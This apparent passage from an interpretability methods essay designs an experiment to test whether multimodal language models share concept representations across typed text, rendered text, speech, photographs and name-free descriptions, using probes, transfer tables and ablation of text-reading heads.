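Some experiments measure activations at a point where they are almost certain to reflect the word the model is about to write. Xu and colleagues recorded activations at the arrow, just before the model wrote the object's name, and Keeman recorded them just before the model named the emotion. Xu and colleagues also found that the grids became more alike as the model got better at finding the right word. That would happen whether the activations represented the object or mostly represented the next word.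 The Tylenol messages are less open to this objection because the user doesn't ask the model to name an emotion.

Researchers can reduce the risk by recording activations in the middle of a description, in a task that never asks for the name. They can also check whether the probe succeeds at a layer where the logit lens can't yet find the name. This check only partly helps, because the logit lens often misses information in earlier layers. In the copies of Qwen3-8B that refused to give clues, the logit lens sometimes ranked the secret word no better than a baseline with shuffled labels. The probes were nearly perfect, but they may have been detecting which copy it was rather than the secret word.

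Names with two meanings offer another test. Descriptions of a flying mammal that hangs upside down and of the club used in baseball both describe something called a "bat". If a probe for the animal detects only the name, it should respond to both descriptions. If it responds only to the animal's description, the model might still have a separate internal name for each meaning, but a name that specific would function much like a concept.

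## Combining all the forms in one experiment

No published experiment seems to present each concept in all four forms, as a photograph, rendered text, speech and a description without the name. Researchers can build one from studies that each cover two or three of these forms. Rey and colleagues, for example, gave their patients pictures, written names and spoken names, but no descriptions.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design for an AI model. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni 25 texts, 25 audio clips and 25 images for each of five emotions, then fitted a probe on one modality and tested it on the others. The probes beat chance (20%) in all six directions, with 55.8% accuracy from audio to text and 56.8% from images to text. But the experiment treats all text as one form and doesn't include rendered text.

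In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether classifiers transfer between photographs and rendered text in three image encoders with about a billion parameters each. At every layer, they trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on the rendered names of the things pictured, then did the reverse. In CLIP, recognition of photographs began to rise steeply about 40% of the way through the network, and recognition of rendered words at about 60%. Transfer between the two rose noticeably only after 90%, so a test at one middle layer would have missed it. In the other two encoders, which were trained without captions, transfer stayed near chance at every layer.

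### Choosing concepts and distractors

The experiment needs an open model that accepts typed text, images and audio, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, and preferably a second model from another developer. The concepts should be easy to photograph, have common one-word names and form groups of closely related concepts. Five groups of six would be enough. One group could be dog, wolf, fox, cat, sheep and goat, and another six musical instruments. Each concept's distractors are then the other five members of its group.

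Transfer is too easy when the distractors are very different from the target concept. A probe that only has to tell dogs from violins could succeed by detecting animals. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed two directions, one for how pleasant an emotion is and one for how intense, transfer between modalities fell to 17.6%, about chance. Their probes had apparently relied more on these two broad contrasts than on features specific to each of the five emotions.

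Some distractors should resemble the concept's name rather than the thing it refers to. Karki and colleagues compared photographs with 90 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". The photographs matched the right word clearly better than the other word only in CLIP's deepest layers. Researchers could run the trained dog probe on "dig" and "fog" as typed text, images of text and speech, and also on sentences about hot dogs.

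The experiment uses 100 examples of each concept in each form, for a total of 15,000 inputs. Half of the examples are for fitting the probes and half for testing them, and each probe gets ten negative examples from each of the five distractors. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, an AUROC of 0.80 for one concept is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, compared with about 0.12 with 25 of each. Averages over many concepts are more precise.

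Whole concepts should be held out, even though a dog probe can only be tested on dogs. The researchers can use two of the five groups to choose the layer, the probe's settings and the heads to switch off, and keep the 18 concepts in the other three groups for the final scores. For a broad concept such as "animal", they should also leave out whole species when fitting the probe, as Foo and Lee did with categories of harmful request.

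### Building the five forms

**Typed text.** Each sentence template should appear with all six names in a group, as in "The dog slept by the door" and "The goat slept by the door", so that only the name reveals the concept. A probe fitted on these sentences may well detect only the word, and the other forms will test whether it does. Half of the templates should appear only in the test set.

**Rendered text.** The researchers render the same sentences in about ten fonts and in several sizes, colours and positions, use each combination equally often for every concept, and save some fonts for testing. Plain white backgrounds are risky, because the Qwen3-VL models that Feucht and colleagues tested could read few single words on them. A textured background without recognisable objects is safer. In a separate run, the model should transcribe every image to show that it can read the text. A word's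 width can also reveal which word it is, since "dog" is narrower than "sheep". Karki and colleagues measured this effect by replacing words with blank rectangles of matching width. In this experiment, a probe fitted on such rectangles should do no better than chance.

For the speech form, several synthetic voices and a few people read the same sentences aloud. Every voice has to read every concept, and some voices should appear only in the test set. It is best to avoid names like "hare" that sound like other words.

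A text detector can find most stray writing in the photographs, but a person should also look for watermarks, signs and name tags on collars. It is better to replace a photograph that contains writing than to paint the writing out, because painting may leave traces. The researchers should then cover the animals and check whether a probe can still distinguish dog photographs from goat photographs by the background. If it can, the photographs need more varied settings.

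**Name-free descriptions.** Several writers describe each concept, and a filter rejects any description that contains the name, a synonym or a word with the same root. Five people who haven't seen the list of concepts then say what each description refers to, and a description stays in if at least four of them are right. Vocabulary alone can reveal a concept, so the probe's score has to be reported with a bag-of-words baseline. The descriptions in the fitting and test sets should also be worded differently. Foo and Lee's limit for reworded requests, less than 30% of words in common, would work here.

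All versions of one sentence must stay on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, a probe could do well on a spoken sentence because it had been fitted on the typed version. Cho and Park (2026) follow this rule in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, where they present questions both as audio and as images.

The experiment could add two more forms by reading the descriptions aloud and rendering their text as images. This would separate the effect of leaving out the name from the effect of switching between text, speech and images. For animals and instruments, the experiment could also add sounds without words, like the clips in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*.

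Every input should come with the same neutral instruction and no question. If the right answer were "dog" in every form, a probe could detect the answer the model was preparing instead of the concept. *Subpopulations of neurons in the perirhinal cortex* describes a check for this problem in a brain. A classifier could identify an object from neural activity whether the object was seen or heard, but each object also required a particular response. The researchers ran the same classifier on other stimuli that required the same responses. It did significantly worse, so the response alone couldn't explain the transfer.

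### The transfer table

For each concept, the researchers fit one probe on each form and test it on all five. This gives a transfer table of 25 AUROCs, which they average over the 18 test concepts. Every score in a table must come from the same layer.

Averaging the activation over an input's own tokens is a good way to find where the concept is present. But text-reading heads may carry words from the image tokens to later positions, which this average would miss. The researchers should therefore also record the activation at the end of a fixed phrase that follows every input, and make a second table from it.

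The scores on the diagonal, where the training and test forms are the same, show how well a probe does without a change of form. The test items should still use new templates, fonts, voices and sources of photographs. An emotion probe tested by Wang and colleagues lost 16.5 points of accuracy when moved between two collections of typed text, and lost a further 26.1 points with a change of modality. Without the comparison between text collections, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of modality.

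A cross-form score is hard to interpret without the score for the test form itself. Normalised transfer combines them:

normalised transfer = (cross AUROC − 0.5) / (within AUROC − 0.5)

The cross AUROC comes from a probe fitted on another form, and the within AUROC from a probe fitted and tested on the test form. Suppose a typed-text probe scores 0.80 on photographs and a photograph probe scores 0.95. Normalised transfer is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.67, so the typed-text probe achieves two thirds of the photograph probe's improvement over guessing. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 would give 0.84, but a probe that guesses at random would then score 0.53.

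A value of 0 means no transfer, 1 means the borrowed probe works as well as the form's own, and a negative value means the borrowed probe tends to rank the examples in the wrong order. The recovery score that Zeng and colleagues used for steering has the same structure but doesn't subtract a chance level. Karki and colleagues do subtract chance, but they compare the result with perfect accuracy instead of the within-form score. On their scale, an AUROC of 0.80 would count as 0.60 however hard the photographs were to classify.

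The normalised transfer ratio becomes unstable when the within-form score is low. *Identifying Object Categories from Event-Related EEG* reports on classifiers that used electrical activity at the scalp to identify what kind of object people were perceiving. Average accuracy was 0.79 for pictures, 0.61 for spoken names and 0.56 for written names, where chance is 0.5. With these within-form scores, a change of 0.02 in a cross-form score would change the ratio by 0.07 for pictures but by 0.33 for written names. A sensible rule is to report the ratio only when the within-form AUROC is at least 0.70, and always to give the raw scores as well.

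Values below 1 are normal. According to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, decoders of human brain activity always do worse on a modality they weren't trained on. This may be because nothing in their training encourages them to ignore features specific to one modality. To test this, researchers can fit a probe on four forms at once and run it on the fifth. If it transfers much better than probes fitted on a single form, the single-form probes had picked up form-specific features even though a shared direction was available.

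### Correcting for a modality offset

The table uses AUROC because a modality offset can ruin a probe's accuracy but not its ranking. Suppose a typed-text probe labels anything above 0 a dog, and gives eight photographs these invented scores:

| Photographs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 3.2, 2.7, 2.4, 1.9 |
| Goats | 2.1, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 |

All eight scores are above 0, so the probe classifies every animal as a dog and its accuracy is 50%. But the dog scores higher in 15 of the 16 dog-goat pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. Subtracting the average score, 2.0, from every score puts three of the four dogs above 0 and three of the four goats below, which raises accuracy to 75% and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

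Centring of this kind is legitimate if the researchers subtract the same constant from all examples of a form and estimate it from fitting examples that include equal numbers of every concept. Using separate constants for dogs and goats isn't legitimate, because choosing the constant requires knowing which concept the example contains. If centring changes a linear probe's AUROC within one form, the analysis contains a mistake.

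Centring also assumes that the form of each input is known. In deployment, it is known whether an input is audio or an image, but not whether an image is a photograph or rendered text. If photographs and rendered text need different constants, accuracy after centring will overstate how well a deployed monitor would work.

The offset may have affected Wang and colleagues' results. They subtracted the average of the modality they had fitted the probe on, even when they tested it on another. With five emotions, an offset can raise the score for one emotion on every input and so lower accuracy, so their accuracies of 55.8% and 56.8% may understate how much the modalities share. An AUROC for each emotion against the others would avoid the problem.

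### Three possible results

The AUROCs in the next three tables are invented. The rows show the form used to fit the probe, and the columns show the form used to test it.

If the only thing the forms share is a detector for the word, the table might look like this:

| Fitted on | Typed | Rendered | Speech | Photograph | Name-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
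| Rendered | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Photograph | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Name-free | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Probes transfer well among typed text, rendered text and speech, which all contain the name, and hardly at all to photographs and descriptions. Photographs and descriptions still score high on the diagonal, where the probe is fitted and tested on the same form, because it can use fur in the photographs or vocabulary in the descriptions. Normalised transfer from typed text is 0.43 / 0.47 = 0.91 for rendered text and 0.02 / 0.47 = 0.04 for photographs. Researchers who tested only the three forms containing the name would wrongly conclude that they had found a concept.

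If the model has a shared concept, every score should be well above chance:

| Fitted on | Typed | Rendered | Speech | Photograph | Name-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rendered | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Photograph | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Name-free | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

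Normalised transfer from typed text to photographs is now 0.36 / 0.47 = 0.77. A model that silently names whatever it sees or reads about would produce the same table, and a model could score high on speech by transcribing the audio internally.

If the model has a separate detector for each modality, transfer should stop at the boundaries between text, image and audio:

| Fitted on | Typed | Rendered | Speech | Photograph | Name-free |
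|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Rendered | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Speech | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Photograph | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Name-free | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

Here the model links an image of the word "dog" to photographs of dogs, and the typed word to typed descriptions of dogs, but the two detectors use different directions.

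Real results will probably be a mixture, and they may vary by layer. Karki and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that a table from an early layer could show no transfer between rendered text and photographs even if a table from a later layer shows some.

### Switching off the text-reading heads

The ablation tests whether the scores for photographs depend on the components that read. The steps are as follows:

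1. Find the text-reading heads using images of words unrelated to the 30 concepts, such as "window". Leave out the late heads that turn any image content into words.
2. Switch off as few heads as will bring transcription of new words below 10%. Don't look at the scores for photographs while choosing, because that would make the result circular.
3. Draw 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.
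4. Run the 18 test concepts with all heads on, with the selected heads off and with each random set off. Use the probes fitted on the intact model, at a layer after the last ablated head and at the end of the fixed phrase.
5. Score photographs, rendered text, typed text and name-free descriptions separately. Speech can serve as an additional control.

Only the rendered-text column should change much. The rendered-text row should stay about the same, because its probes are frozen and the activations for the other forms don't depend on reading an image. The table shows the predictions for each of the three invented results, with the AUROC before and after the ablation.

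| Result | Typed to rendered | Photograph to rendered | Typed to photograph | Photograph to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word detector | 0.93 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Shared concept | 0.93 → 0.55 | 0.85 → 0.54 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Separate detectors | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.81 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

The score from typed text to photographs is the most informative. If it stays at about 0.86 while reading collapses, the link between the typed word and the photograph doesn't depend on those heads. If it falls to chance while the photograph probe still scores 0.97, the model still represents the dog, but the heads were supplying what photographs shared with typed text.

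The researchers must decide in advance what counts as "intact", because the lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough to show it. They could require that the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes any loss greater than 3 points of naming accuracy or 0.03 of AUROC. Suppose the ablation makes 27 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right among 900 test photographs. The net loss is 1 point, with an interval from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5, so naming is intact by this rule. With only 100 photographs, 3 new errors and 2 new successes would also be a net loss of 1 point, but the interval would run from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 3.4, which is too wide to show whether naming is intact. These intervals treat the photographs as independent, so the researchers should also resample whole concepts.

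This limit applies only to photographs that were not used in the selection, unlike the one-point limit that Hufe and colleagues used as a stopping rule.

Different combinations of losses would have different explanations:

| Photographs | Rendered text | Typed text | Descriptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Lost | Intact | Intact | Recognising photographs doesn't depend on these heads |
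| Lost | Lost | Intact | Intact | The heads carry image content in general, or the ablation damaged vision |
| Intact | Lost | Lost | Intact | The heads copy words from both typed text and images |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | The ablation removed something that all the forms need, or broke the model |
| Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact | The concept in rendered text reaches the probe by another route |

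The random sets help to identify general damage. If they lower the scores for photographs as much as the selected heads do, the loss is not specific to reading.

The researchers can remove text-reading directions instead of heads, as *Where Vision Becomes Text* does, but they need equally strict controls. Cho and Park changed only the directions they intervened on, keeping the layer, strength and method the same. Some directions predicted whether a model would give different answers to an image and a recording. Disturbing these affected its answers no more than disturbing random ones, while disturbing the directions that encoded the answer had a large effect. As further safeguards, Foo and Lee rescale the activation to its original length after removing a direction, so the effect can't come from shrinking it, and they also put the removed component back, which restored 95% of the effect on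 the refusal score in Qwen2.5-Omni.

The experiment should test what the model does as well as measure probe scores. Foo and Lee's ablation lowered the refusal score by similar amounts across four models, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. The tests should ask the model to name the animal in a photograph without choosing from a list, decide whether two photographs show the same kind of animal, transcribe words, and answer typed questions about dogs.

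### Removing the shared direction

If the table suggests a shared concept, the researchers can remove the dog direction found from typed text while the model processes photographs, and check whether it stops recognising dogs. They should use the 12 development concepts to choose the layer, judging each layer by the effect of the removal rather than by the probe's score.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues found that probes transferred to text best at the last layer. Adding a direction for joy at that layer raised the measured joy of the model's writing by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as adding a random direction. Adding it about two thirds of the way through the model raised joy by 0.15, and spreading it over four layers raised joy by 0.55. They describe the difference as 26-fold, but part of it comes from steering four layers instead of one. Still, a researcher who removed the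 dog direction only at the last layer might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that direction.
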